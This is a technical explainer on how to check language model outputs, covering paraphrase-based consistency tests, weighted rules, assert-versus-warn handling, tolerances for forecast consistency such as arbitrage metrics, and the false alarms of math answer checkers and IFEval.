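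Generating errors were the most common cause of false alarms. The frequency of comparison errors varied by task. In question answering, 31% of the false alarms arose because the comparison treated "unknown" and a reply with the same meaning as different. In naming relations, 24% involved pairs like "son" and "successor". Deciding whether one sentence follows from another produced no comparison errors, because the task has only three possible answers, which a program can compare exactly. The readers found only one breach where the rule made no sense for the inputs, although they may have counted cases like "superb" as generating errors.

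Cho and colleagues' false alarm rate averaged 38%. They list 15 sets of results from earlier tests of language software, and in 13 of them even the highest rate was 38% or lower, so they are a little generous in calling their own rate comparable. One possible reason for their high rate is that they tried many rules on tasks the rules weren't designed for.

The rules also missed many wrong outputs. The datasets came with answer keys, so Cho and colleagues could check the output for each original input. In about 27% of groups, that output was wrong but the group passed, probably because the model made a similar mistake on the changed input. In another 10%, the output was wrong and the group broke the rule. The rules flagged little more than a quarter of the groups that began with a wrong output. The true share may be somewhat higher, because the key for naming relations lists one answer where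 several can be right, and that task had by far the largest share of apparent misses.

In a further 11% of groups, the outputs broke the rule although the first one was right. Cho and colleagues present these as faults that the answer key could not reveal, since it covers only the original input. Some are, but two correct answers in different words would also be counted, so the share of groups with newly found faults is smaller than 11%.

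### Comparing answers by similarity

To compare free-text answers, Cho and colleagues used a small language model that scores the similarity of each pair of texts. They first applied a threshold of 0.6, taken from an earlier tool, to some trial outputs. After reviewing these by hand, they chose thresholds that kept 75% of the genuine breaches. Two answers had to score at least 0.8 to count as the same, and at most 0.4 to count as different.

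The aim was to reduce false alarms, but the trial missed a quarter of the genuine breaches as a result. The gap between the thresholds also means that a pair of answers with a similarity score of 0.6 breaks either kind of rule, because it is too different for a rule that expects the same answer and too similar for a rule that expects a new one.

Terragni points out that the similarity score effectively becomes part of the check. If two teams both test whether paraphrases get the same answer but use different similarity models, they are running different checks and can't compare their breach rates.

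### Running the failed tests again

Repeating failed tests did not help Cho and colleagues tell genuine breaches from false alarms. Language models give varying answers, so a tester might expect genuine breaches to recur more often. Cho and colleagues ran all 99,099 failed groups nine more times with the same inputs. Of the breaches they had read, 21% of the genuine ones and 23% of the false alarms failed all ten runs.

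The two percentages are close by coincidence. False alarms caused by badly generated inputs failed all ten runs 46% of the time, because each run used the same bad input. False alarms caused by the comparison did so at most 11% of the time, because the model usually worded its answer in a way the comparison accepted in at least one run. The average of these rates was close to the rate for genuine breaches.

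Repeating a test can therefore help remove comparison errors, though a tester who keeps only the breaches that appear in every run also discards 79% of the genuine ones. Repetition can't remove generating errors unless the tester produces a new paraphrase for each run, which Cho and colleagues did not do.

### Better paraphrases

The three models in the study date from 2023 and 2024, so the 18% breach rate is a poor guide to current ones. But a better model can increase the share of alarms that are false. Suppose that a generator mistakenly changes the right answer in 50 of every 1,000 paraphrases, and that the model answers all 50 correctly, raising 50 false alarms. If the model is inconsistent on 10% of the other 950, there are 95 genuine breaches, and precision is 66%. If a better model is inconsistent on only 2%, there are 19 genuine breaches and still 50 false alarms, so precision drops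 to 28%. This is the base-rate problem again, and the remedy is a generator that makes fewer mistakes.

Some kinds of rewrite are much more likely to preserve meaning than others. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) presents an IBM library of 68 rewrites and measures how well they preserve meaning, using a language model, Llama 3.3, to compare 313 pairs of original and rewritten texts. The model judged the meaning to be the same in every pair where the rewrite changed only formatting, such as tabs and line breaks, and in 74% of pairs where it changed words, for example by adding typos or substituting synonyms. For control rewrites that changed the content on purpose, the rate was 15%. The model's judgments are fallible, since it also gave low scores to rewrites that replace letters with similar-looking characters, which a person can read easily.

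Formatting rules are therefore close to hard constraints, at least when the task doesn't depend on the layout. They can still catch errors. In an example from Cho and colleagues, a passage contained only the fact that the area where a glacier forms is called a cirque. The question was which geological features are formed by glaciers, and the instructions were to use only the passage and to write "unknown" if it didn't contain the answer. OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly wrote "unknown", but it answered "cirque" when the tool added random spaces to the input.

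Paraphrases test more than formatting does, because users really do word the same question in different ways. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, used three filters to make theirs safer:

1. They discarded a paraphrase if it shared 80% or more of its words with the original, counting against the shorter text, because such a small change tests very little.
2. They asked GPT-4.1-mini whether the two questions sought exactly the same information.
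3. They used a separate model to check that each question followed from the other. If the entailment ran only one way, one version had probably lost or gained a condition.

People then judged about 1,250 of the pairs and agreed with the filters on 92 to 98% of them, depending on the dataset. GPT-4.1-mini had also written the paraphrases, so it may have overlooked some of its own mistakes, but the human check limits how many it could have missed.

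Inconsistency remained after the filtering. Across 13 models and four sets of factual and mathematical questions, the verdict on the original wording differed from the majority verdict across all wordings for up to 23% of questions. Bad paraphrases probably explain little of this, because a single one rarely changes a majority. Faghih and colleagues also report that up to 47% of questions received conflicting verdicts across their wordings. Bad paraphrases could explain more of this figure, because one is enough to produce a conflict. If 5% of paraphrases are bad and each question has five, about 23% of questions have at least one bad paraphrase.

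### Giving a rule a weight

A developer can keep a rule that has exceptions and penalize violations of it less heavily. *BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) does this with weights, in a system built around a question-answering model. The system stores the model's yes-or-no answers as beliefs, each weighted by the model's confidence. Each rule that connects beliefs also has a weight. The penalty for reversing a belief or leaving a rule broken is the weight of that belief or rule. A program called a constraint solver then finds the set of answers with the lowest total penalty.

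In one case from their tests, the model answered that a pine is a plant and also that a pine is a vertebrate. Suppose the first belief has a weight of 0.9 and the second 0.6, and there is a rule that no plant is a vertebrate. The table shows the penalty for each way of resolving the contradiction.

| | Rule weighs 0.8 | Rule weighs 0.4 | Rule has unlimited weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep both beliefs and break the rule | 0.8 | **0.4** | unlimited |
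| Give up "a pine is a vertebrate" | **0.6** | 0.6 | **0.6** |
| Give up "a pine is a plant" | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

If the rule has a weight of 0.8, the solver gets the lowest total penalty by dropping the weaker belief, but at 0.4 it does so by keeping both and breaking the rule. A hard constraint is a rule with unlimited weight, which the solver breaks only when it has no alternative. Even then, the solver chooses between the two beliefs based on the model's confidence in each, and a model can be more confident in the wrong one.

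When there are more beliefs, the rules help the solver decide which one to give up. In the real case, the model also believed that a pine is a tree, so giving up "a pine is a plant" would have broken other rules. The solver correctly gave up "a pine is a vertebrate" instead.

The weights of beliefs and rules have to be on the same scale, but there is no natural way to convert a model's confidence into the strength of a rule. Kassner and colleagues multiplied all the confidences by a single factor, which they tuned on separate data. They also tuned the rule weights, but used only two for the whole collection. One was for rules such as "a dog has a tail" and "a dog is not a bird", and the other was for weaker rules that run backwards, from having a tail to being one of the animals with tails. The weights therefore didn't reflect how many exceptions each rule has.

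They tested the system on 12,525 statements about 85 plants and animals, with 2,612 rules. The model's answers respected 72.5% of the applicable rules without the solver and 96.0% with it. Accuracy also rose, from an F1 score of 69.3 to 85.8. F1 combines precision and recall, here for statements that the system calls true, and has a maximum of 100. Most of the model's errors were false statements that it accepted, such as "a poodle is a bathroom", so there were many errors for the rules to remove.

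The gain in accuracy is probably overstated. People labelled only some of the statements by hand, and Kassner and colleagues derived the other labels from the same rules that the solver enforces. Where a rule had an exception, those labels could contain the same mistake as the repaired beliefs.

Adding up weights can also cause errors. The model correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, but the solver reversed this. The model had also answered that rats catch mice and have tails, and several weak rules connected these traits with cats. Together, those rules outweighed the strong rule that a rat is not a feline. With made-up numbers, three weak rules at 0.3 each have a total weight of 0.9, which is more than one strong rule at 0.8. Adding the weights treats each rule as separate evidence, but nearly every animal that catches mice has a tail, so the tail adds little evidence beyond the mouse-catching.

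An unlimited weight on the rat rule would have prevented this mistake. But a rule with unlimited weight has to be right every time, since no amount of evidence can outweigh it, and many of the rules in *BeliefBank* are not. For example, Kassner and colleagues assumed that neighbouring categories in a dictionary's hierarchy never overlap, which they describe as an approximation.

### Stopping or warning

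*DSPy Assertions* (Singhvi, Shetty and colleagues, 2023) introduces two commands, *Assert* and *Suggest*, for handling broken rules in DSPy, a framework for building programs out of calls to language models. Both test a condition, such as whether a search query is shorter than 100 characters. If the condition fails, they send the model its failed output with an error message and ask it to try again, up to a fixed number of times. If the output still fails after the last retry, *Assert* stops the program with an error, while *Suggest* logs a warning and lets the program continue.

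Assert suits hard constraints, because a breach means something is definitely wrong and later steps would build on the mistake. With a soft constraint, Assert can stop runs that are acceptable. Suppose a program contains 20 Assert commands, and each raises a false alarm on 1% of acceptable runs even after the retries. If the false alarms are independent, about 18% of acceptable runs will stop. With Suggest, all the acceptable runs would finish, but so would the runs with real errors, and somebody would have to read the warnings to find them.

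Retries also have a drawback, because they push the model to change its output. Singhvi and colleagues tested this by having OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo write quiz questions in JSON, a strict data format that a program can check exactly. Retries raised the share of correctly formatted outputs from 37.6% to 98.8% and the share of valid quiz questions from 30.5% to 70.5%.

Retrying worked less well for tweets, where the rules included having no hashtags, being engaging and staying faithful to the source. Retries raised the share without hashtags from 19.8% to 67.6%, but the share faithful to the source fell from 79.0% to 70.4%, and the share containing the right answer fell from 46.0% to 41.0%. Overall quality barely changed. Singhvi and colleagues blame conflicting suggestions, where fixing one breach undoes the fix for another.

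DSPy no longer supports these commands. Their replacements, described in DSPy's *Output Refinement*, use a score and a threshold instead of a pass-or-fail condition. One, BestOfN, runs the model up to a set number of times and returns the first output that reaches the threshold. If none does, it returns the output with the highest score. This behavior is closer to Suggest than to Assert, so a developer who needs the program to stop has to add a test of the final output.

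Other current tools still offer the choice directly. In Guardrails AI, a library for checking language model outputs, the "exception" setting raises an error when a check fails, while "noop" returns the output unchanged and records the failure. Guardrails AI's *OnFail Actions* also lists settings that ask the model again, correct the output or withhold it. Developers choose the setting for each check, so the same program can stop on invalid JSON but only record a doubtful tone.

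Amazon's cloud service has two similar settings for harmful content, "block" and "detect". In detect mode, the filter records what it would have flagged but takes no action. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* recommends trying a filter in this mode first and checking its false alarms and misses before letting it block. Its example is a violence filter at the "high" strength setting, which blocks a text even when the filter has low confidence that it is violent. Detect mode lets the developer find out, before any users are affected, how many acceptable texts that setting would block.

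## Setting a tolerance when answers are noisy

The laws of probability are exact, so a model that gives rain tomorrow a 70% chance should give no rain a 30% chance. But a check that flagged every departure would flag far too much, because language models often give slightly different probabilities from run to run and tend to round them. Forecasts for rain and no rain that add up to 101% can't both be right, but the error is too small to justify discarding them.

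Whoever builds the check sets a tolerance, which changes what counts as a bad output. Forecasts are acceptable if they are about as consistent as those of a good but slightly noisy forecaster. Flagging such forecasts is a false alarm, even though at least one of them must be slightly wrong.

### A fixed threshold

In 2023, Fluri and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 against four rules on 380 groups of forecasting questions. They measured the size of each breach on a scale from 0 to 1 and called breaches above 0.2 strong.

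| Rule | Size of the breach | GPT-3.5-turbo, strong breaches | GPT-4, strong breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation: an event and its opposite add up to 1 | Distance of the sum from 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase: four wordings get the same probability | Highest minus lowest | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity: forecasts for five years move in one direction | How far their order departs from the right one | 42.0% | 16.0% |
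| Bayes' rule: P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | Square root of the difference between the two sides | 68.6% | 58.8% |

GPT-4 was much more consistent on the first three rules but not on Bayes' rule, which equates two ways of calculating the probability that A and B both happen. Fluri and colleagues took this as a sign that complicated rules may keep exposing errors as models improve.

The threshold of 0.2 is much stricter for Bayes' rule than for negation, though, because the square root means that a difference of only 0.04 between the two sides reaches it. Suppose a model gives A and B a 50% chance each, B a 60% chance if A happens, and A a 50% chance if B happens. The two sides are 0.30 and 0.25, and the square root of the difference is 0.22, a strong breach. Changing one forecast by 10 percentage points would remove the breach, whereas a negation pair can be 20 points off and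 still pass. So the table doesn't show that GPT-4 was five times worse at Bayes' rule than at negation. But the lack of progress on Bayes' rule looks real, because the average breach, which doesn't depend on the threshold, fell only from 0.28 to 0.25, compared with a fall from 0.34 to 0.10 for negation.

To find out how much of the inconsistency was noise, Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo each question four times in identical words instead of in four paraphrases. Even though each answer was the median of several runs, the answers differed by more than 0.2 in 6% of groups, about a fifth of the rate for paraphrases. Both models also tended to answer in multiples of 5%, which could increase some breaches by as much as 0.05. A threshold of 0.2 is large enough to filter out that rounding and most of the noise.

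The tolerance is also wide enough to miss many errors. Many of GPT-3.5-turbo's worst negation violations came from overlooking the word "not", or from reporting the probability of the original event when the question was about its opposite. If the event has a 90% chance, the model answers 90% to both questions, and the answers add up to 1.8 instead of 1. The same mistake on an event with a 55% chance gives a sum of 1.1, which passes the check.

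### The profit a trader could guarantee

A fixed threshold also treats a 10-point gap the same wherever it occurs. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) compares two pairs of forecasts for an event and its opposite, one of 50% and 60% and the other of 89% and 1%. Both sums are 10 points away from 100%, but the second contradiction is more serious. The 89% forecast leaves an 11% chance that the event won't happen, while the other forecast in that pair puts the chance at 1%. Somebody insuring against that outcome would charge eleven times as much based on the 89% forecast.

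Their *arbitrage metric* captures this by treating the forecasts as prices in a betting market. If the prices contradict one another, a trader can combine bets to make money whatever happens. With fixed prices, the trader could repeat the bets without limit, so any contradiction would be worth an infinite amount. Paleka and colleagues therefore assume a dealer who changes the price in response to each trade. A trader who moves the price of a claim from $q$ to $p$ earns $\ln p - \ln q$ if the claim turns out true, and $\ln(1-p) - \ln(1-q)$ if it turns out false.

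For the forecasts of 50% and 60%, the calculation goes like this:

1. The trader moves the price of the event from 0.5 to some value $p$, and the price of its opposite from 0.6 to $1-p$, so that the two prices are consistent.
2. If the event happens, the trader earns $\ln(p/0.5) + \ln(p/0.4)$. The 0.4 is the probability that the second forecast left for the event.
3. If it doesn't happen, the trader earns $\ln((1-p)/0.5) + \ln((1-p)/0.6)$.
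4. The guaranteed profit is the smaller of the two amounts. It is largest when they are equal, which happens at $p \approx 0.449$, and both are then about 0.010.

With $a$ for the forecast of the event and $b$ for the forecast of its opposite, the general formula is

$$V(a, b) = -2 \ln\left(\sqrt{a(1-b)} + \sqrt{(1-a)\,b}\right).$$

If $a + b = 1$, the two square roots add up to 1 and the profit is zero. For 50% and 60%, the square roots are 0.447 and 0.548, and the profit is 0.010. For 89% and 1%, they are 0.939 and 0.033, and the profit is 0.057, more than five times as much, even though both pairs have sums 10 percentage points away from 100%.

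Paleka and colleagues count a group as a breach if the profit is 0.01 or more. They admit they had to pick some number, and chose the one that corresponds to giving the two main American parties a combined 110% chance of winning the presidency. In percentage points, the tolerance is smaller for probabilities near 0% or 100%. If the model gives an event a 50% chance, the check flags the pair only when the forecast for the opposite implies that the event's chance is above about 60%. If the model gives the event 10%, the limit is about 17%, and if it gives 1%, the limit is about 4%.

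That suits someone who cares about the difference between a 1% and a 5% chance of a disaster, but it also makes the check sensitive to rounding. A model that gives an unlikely event a 1% chance of happening and rounds the chance of it not happening to 95% scores 0.016, so the check flags it.

The metric has the advantage of using the same unit for every rule. Paleka and colleagues applied it to ten rules, some involving four forecasts, and a profit of 0.01 means the same for each. Most of the rules have no simple formula for the profit, so a program computes it numerically.

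### Counting standard deviations

A second metric in the same work is based on a model of the noise, in which a hypothetical forecaster runs a perfect simulator of the world 400 times and reports how often the event happens. With only 400 runs, the reports scatter around the true probability $p$ with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/400}$, which is 2.5 percentage points for an event with a 50% chance and 0.5 points for one with a 1% chance.

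The metric compares the size of a breach with the scatter that such a forecaster would show. For negation it is

$$\frac{|a + b - 1|}{\sqrt{a(1-a) + b(1-b) + 0.001}},$$

where the 0.001 only prevents division by zero. Paleka and colleagues flag a group if the result is above 0.129. The number is 2.58 × 0.05, where 0.05 is $1/\sqrt{400}$ and 2.58 is the number of standard deviations that random scatter exceeds 1% of the time. Forecasts of 50% and 59% score 0.128 and just pass, 50% and 60% score 0.143, and 89% and 1% score 0.303. They chose these settings so that the two metrics would roughly agree on simple cases.

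Unlike the 0.01 mark, this one comes with a false-alarm rate, about 1% for a forecaster with exactly the assumed noise. But the 400 runs are an assumption, and Paleka and colleagues left measuring the noise of particular models to later work. If a model's forecasts scatter twice as widely, around 20% of its negation pairs will exceed the mark through noise alone. A developer can avoid this by repeating some questions and setting the tolerance from the scatter in the model's answers.

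### Moving the mark

Suppose a model's forecasts near 50% vary independently with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. The sum of the forecasts for an event and its opposite then has a standard deviation of 3.5 points. The table compares a forecaster whose sums average 100%, so every flag is a false alarm, with one whose sums average 110%, so every pass is a miss.

| Tolerance | False alarms (sums average 100%) | Misses (sums average 110%) |
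|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 57% | 1% |
| 5 points | 16% | 8% |
| 9 points | 1% | 39% |
| 15 points | almost none | 92% |

No tolerance in the table keeps both errors low, but averaging several runs does because it reduces the noise. With four runs per question, the standard deviation halves, and a tolerance of 4.5 points gives about 1% false alarms and misses about one in a thousand inconsistent pairs.

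This costs four times as much, and it tests the average answer, although a user normally sees only one. Fluri and colleagues argue that it is fair to count random variation as inconsistency when the stakes are high. Someone who will act on a single forecast should probably test single forecasts and accept that noise will cause some of the flags.

A breach rate means little unless the tolerance is also given. At the 0.01 tolerance, OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, broke the negation rule on 58% of questions from forecasting websites. GPT-4 had broken it on 10.9% of questions a year earlier, but with a tolerance about twice as wide for events near 50% and wider still for unlikely ones. The two figures therefore don't show that o1-mini was less consistent than GPT-4.

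The tolerance can change which rule a model seems to break most. When Fluri and colleagues ran their chess tests on the version of Stockfish that evaluates positions with a neural network, rotating or reflecting the board changed the score by more than 0.05 in 7.5% of positions, the lowest rate of the four rules. Playing the recommended move changed it by that much in 25.6%. For changes above 0.5, the order of these two rules reversed. Rotations and reflections had the highest rate of the four, at 1.8%, while recommended moves had a rate of 1.1%. A developer who tried only one tolerance would have drawn the wrong conclusion about where either the engine's small errors or its large ones occurred.

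### Are inconsistent forecasters less accurate?

A forecaster can be perfectly consistent but inaccurate, so consistency is a useful stand-in for accuracy only if more consistent forecasters also tend to be more accurate. The usual measure of accuracy is the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

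Paleka and colleagues tested eight language models from 2024 as forecasters, most of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning. The questions had been resolved, but only after the models were trained. The researchers took 242 from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and generated 1,000 from news articles. The table gives the correlation between the average arbitrage profit and the Brier score for some of the rules. A positive number means that less consistent forecasters were also less accurate.

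| Rule | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional: P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The same with a third event, C | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Conjunction: P(A and B) lies within the range that P(A) and P(B) allow | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| All ten rules together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional rules look the most useful because they do well on both sets of questions. Negation predicts worse accuracy on one set and slightly better accuracy on the other, so it is unlikely to be a reliable guide.

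These numbers are unreliable because they come from at most 14 forecasters, several of which were the same model with a different prompt. Paleka and colleagues left out any forecaster that did worse than always answering 50%. With so few forecasters, a correlation of −0.36 could easily be chance. The 0.92 is also the highest of 40 correlations (ten rules, two metrics and two sets of questions), so it probably overstates the true correlation for the conditional rule.

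Paleka and colleagues warn that the pattern may not hold for future forecasters, and that it exists partly because better models do better at both things. For comparison, they correlated the Brier score with the models' error rates on college-level questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test. The correlation was 0.55 for the forecasting sites and 0.38 for the news questions, not far below the 0.62 and 0.49 for all ten rules. The standard-deviation metric had higher correlations, 0.85 and 0.66.

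A correlation between forecasters also doesn't show which of a model's forecasts to distrust. It could be high even if the forecasts the check flags are at least as accurate as the ones it passes.

### Fifteen newer models

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. (A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes a profit whatever happens.) They gave each model a stock's last 60 daily returns, without naming the stock, and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in one of four ranges, or in some combination of them. They asked 14 such questions for each stock and day, each in a separate session.

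They also measured the profit a trader could guarantee, but with fixed prices and a limit on the total stake. In one case a model gave two neighbouring ranges 40.00% and 38.33%, a total of 78.33%, but gave the combined range 81.67%. A trader who splits the stake equally between the three bets gains a third of the gap, or 0.011 per unit staked. This profit also equals the smallest amount by which the forecasts could be allowed to move, up or down, to make them all consistent, so at least one of the 14 forecasts must be wrong by at least that much. By this measure, forecasts of 50% and 60% for an event and its opposite score 0.05, as do forecasts of 89% and 1%, so the scores aren't comparable with the 0.01 mark.

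The most consistent model was OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, with an average profit of 0.0021. The least consistent, Mistral Small 3.2, averaged 0.199, so its worst forecast in a typical set was off by about 20 points or more. Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, as one might expect when predicting stock returns. Still, the models' rankings by consistency and by accuracy agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

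This supports the earlier finding with newer models, but it covers only one narrow kind of question. Some of the models may also have seen the returns in training, which would raise their accuracy scores without improving their forecasts.

Noise explains little of GPT-OSS-120B's errors. Andrews and Sarkar ran every question five times, and 95% of the answers were identical in all five runs. They asked for four decimal places, so rounding could account for a profit of at most 0.00005. A developer could therefore set a very small tolerance for this model. A tolerance of 0.001 flags 48 of the 100 sets of forecasts, but 0.005 flags only 15 and 0.01 only 6.

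A fixed tolerance also becomes stricter as the number of questions grows, because an extra question can raise the guaranteed profit but never lower it. When Andrews and Sarkar asked about two stocks, adding questions about both at once more than doubled the average profit, adding 0.0024 to the original 0.0021.

Inconsistency also rose when the person asking mentioned having had coffee that morning or having a phone battery at 70%, and it rose most when they said "my gut says the probability is around 70%". A check that uses only prompts without such remarks may therefore make a model look more consistent than it is in ordinary use.

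### Making the forecasts consistent

If inconsistent forecasters are less accurate, making a forecaster more consistent might also make it more accurate. Fluri and colleagues tried to make models more consistent by instructing them to write down the opposite question and consider both before answering, but this didn't make them more consistent in general. GPT-4's strong negation breaches fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but its paraphrase breaches rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, and its Bayes' rule breaches rose from 58.8% to 68.6%. The Bayes' rule increase amounts to only five of 51 groups, and GPT-3.5-turbo improved on Bayes' rule, so the instruction may not have done any harm.

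Paleka and colleagues went further with a program called ArbitrageForecaster. It asks a model about an event and some related questions, works out the consistent prices that the trader would choose, and returns the price for the event. This should help because, whatever happens, the consistent forecasts score better than the original ones by exactly the trader's profit. The score here is the logarithmic score, another measure of accuracy, added up over the group of questions.

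They applied it to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, one rule at a time for up to four rounds. The table shows the results on the news questions after four rounds.

| Rule enforced | Groups breaking that rule, before and after | Brier score, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 43% → 9% | 0.185 → 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 27% → 3% | 0.185 → 0.175 |
| Expected evidence | 27% → 20% | 0.185 → 0.173 |

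Enforcing the negation rule made the forecasts less accurate and raised the share of groups that broke the conjunction rule from 20% to 65%. Enforcing the paraphrase rule barely changed how well the forecasts followed the negation rule. Enforcing expected evidence worked best, with a slightly better Brier score and a lower average profit across the ten rules. Under this rule, the probability of A must equal the average of its probabilities with and without B, weighted by how likely B is. Paleka and colleagues conclude that enforcing one rule doesn't reliably improve either accuracy or how well forecasts follow the other rules, which seems right given the mixed results.

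The guarantee does not carry over because it covers the group of forecasts as a whole, while ArbitrageForecaster returns only one of them. In the worked example, the trader lowered the probability of the event from 50% to 44.9%, which makes that forecast worse if the event happens. The gain comes from the forecast that the event will not happen, which the user never sees.

The repaired forecasts aren't automatically consistent with one another either. Suppose a question gets 50%, a paraphrase of it gets 60%, and a paraphrase of the paraphrase gets 70%. Combining each of the first two forecasts with the next one gives about 55% for the question and 65% for its paraphrase, which are still inconsistent. Repeating the process brings them closer together, but four rounds with all ten rules would cost around $2,500 per question, even with a cheap model.

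Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes the negation, paraphrase and expected evidence rules. By the same arithmetic, this forecaster passes seven of the ten rules. It fails the conditional rules, because 50% of 50% is 25%, not 50%. These rules also had the strongest links to accuracy. That may be a coincidence in such a small sample, but it makes sense to include rules that uninformative answers can't satisfy.

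A model can also satisfy the rules because it sees the related questions together. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions to GPT-OSS-120B in one prompt, its inconsistency almost disappeared. This may be a good way to get consistent forecasts, but a check run this way would pass a model that contradicts itself when asked the same questions one at a time.

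## Checking against an answer key, a test suite or a formal statement

The checks on forecasts compare a model's answers with one another because nobody knows the true probabilities. For many mathematics problems and programming tasks, someone knows the right answer or can write down what a right answer must do, so a program can compare each output with that standard. But the comparison is exact only for the property it tests, which is rarely quite the one the user cares about.

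| Standard | What a pass establishes | What the user usually wants to know |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | The final answer matches the stored one | Did the model solve the problem? |
| Test suite | The program gives the expected results on certain inputs | Does the program work on every input? |
| Formal statement | The proof establishes the statement in the code | Is the theorem that people had in mind true? |
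| Policy in logic | The answer follows from the translated rules | Is the answer right under the real policy? |

### From a response to a verdict

An answer checker for mathematics usually works in three steps:

1. *Extraction.* The checker finds the final answer in the response, for instance by looking for a box that the prompt told the model to put around it.
2. *Normalization.* It removes differences that shouldn't matter, such as extra spaces or the symbols that mark a formula.
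3. *Comparison.* It compares the result with the key, as text, as a number, or with software that can do algebra.

Suppose the key contains 1/2 and the response ends with "so the probability is 0.5." The checker has to find the number, drop the full stop and match 0.5 to 1/2. If any step fails, it marks a correct answer wrong. A wrong answer passes only if extraction or normalization happens to turn it into the correct one, or if the comparison treats two different values as equal. That is much less likely, because a typical checker treats two answers as different unless one of its rules makes them equal.

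Rule-based checkers therefore err mostly by raising false alarms. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, which Gupta and Joshi cite, Huang and colleagues found that at least 99% of the mathematics answers that passed were right, but the checkers flagged 7 to 14% of right answers on average. On general science questions they flagged 42 to 65% of right answers, perhaps because those answers contain more words and units. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, Cai and colleagues found that a rule-based checker flagged 10.4% of right answers and passed no wrong ones.

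The survey also cites *TinyV*, in which Xu and colleagues examined about 226,000 responses that a checker had rejected and found that 38.5% were correct. The checker had most often rejected these because their language, formatting or notation differed from the key. The 38.5% is a share of rejected responses, so with the same checker it would usually be higher for a model that made fewer mistakes.

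### Rewrites that have to pass

Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, measured these errors by applying metamorphic testing to the checker itself. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a full stop. Any flag on a rewrite is therefore a false alarm, and no person has to judge it.

The audit covered four configurations of widely used checkers. Two are settings of Hugging Face's Math-Verify library. One reads LaTeX, the usual notation for typesetting formulas, and the other reads plain expressions. The third configuration applies string rules from the DeepSeek-Math project. The fourth is a cascade that compares answers as text, then as numbers, then with algebra software.

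| Configuration | Passed | Flagged | No verdict | Passed, leaving out synthetic answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String rules | 95.2% | 4.8% | 0% | 87.8% |
| Cascade | 87.3% | 0% | 12.7% | 88.3% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX | 79.9% | 20.1% | 0% | 84.1% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 53.8% | 46.2% | 0% | 57.5% |

The percentages, which range from 53.8% to 95.2%, do not rank the configurations fairly. Xin describes the inputs as identical but scored each configuration only on the forms of answer it claims to handle, which left between 22,953 and 31,266 rewrites. The last column leaves out 2,000 reference answers that Xin generated to cover rare forms. Xin reports that the order stays the same without them, but the top two configurations swap places. The more robust finding is that the two settings of Math-Verify disagreed on 49.9% of the equivalent pairs, so two research groups could use the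 same library on the same responses and report very different scores.

Most of the false alarms had trivial causes. When Math-Verify read LaTeX, whitespace and punctuation accounted for 93% of its failures, and a full stop or a line break at the end of the answer was often enough to cause one. About half of the rewrites in its test changed whitespace or punctuation, and it flagged fewer than 3% of the others. Its false-alarm rate in ordinary use therefore depends heavily on how often models end an answer with a full stop, which the audit did not measure. A developer can prevent many of these false alarms by removing stray characters before the comparison.

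The cascade never flagged equivalent answers, but it crashed or gave no verdict on 12.7% of them, including every set and every unreduced fraction. Its developers have to decide how to count a missing verdict. Counting it as a flag would turn all of these cases into false alarms, while counting it as a pass would let through any wrong answer that crashes the checker. Xin reports missing verdicts separately because otherwise a checker that crashed on every wrong answer of some kind would seem to have correctly rejected them all.

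The cascade also had a systematic miss, which came from its tolerance. It accepts a number if it differs from the key by at most one part in 10,000. If the key is $N$ and the model answers $N + 1$, the relative error is $1/N$, and

$$\frac{1}{N} \le \frac{1}{10{,}000} \quad \text{whenever} \quad N \ge 10{,}000.$$

Xin tried answers that were off by one. Where the key was below 10,000, the cascade rejected all 1,081 answers on which it could give a verdict. Where the key was 10,000 or more, it accepted all 206. The other three configurations rejected every off-by-one answer. A relative tolerance is suitable for rounded decimals but not for counting problems, where 10,001 is wrong if the answer is 10,000. The average miss rate of 16% is misleading because the rate is either 0% or 100%, depending on the size of the key.

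Answer extraction causes similar differences. The configurations accepted between 0% and 75.1% of boxed answers. Xin does not count these rejections as errors, because some checkers are designed to run after another program has extracted the answer from the box. Without that program, these checkers reject nearly every boxed answer. Gupta and Joshi cite *Tülu 3*, where the extraction method alone shifted MATH benchmark scores by up to 10 percentage points.

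### A strict score and a loose one

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a benchmark whose two scores show the trade-off in normalization. IFEval contains only instructions that a short program can check, such as writing more than 400 words or mentioning a keyword at least three times. For the strict score, the program checks the response exactly as the model wrote it. For the loose score, it also checks versions that leave out the asterisks marking bold or italic text, the first line, the last line, or a combination of these, and the response passes if any version passes.

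Suppose a model is told to end an email with a certain sentence and puts part of that sentence in bold. The asterisks make the response fail the strict test, although most people would say the model did what it was told. The loose test avoids this false alarm.

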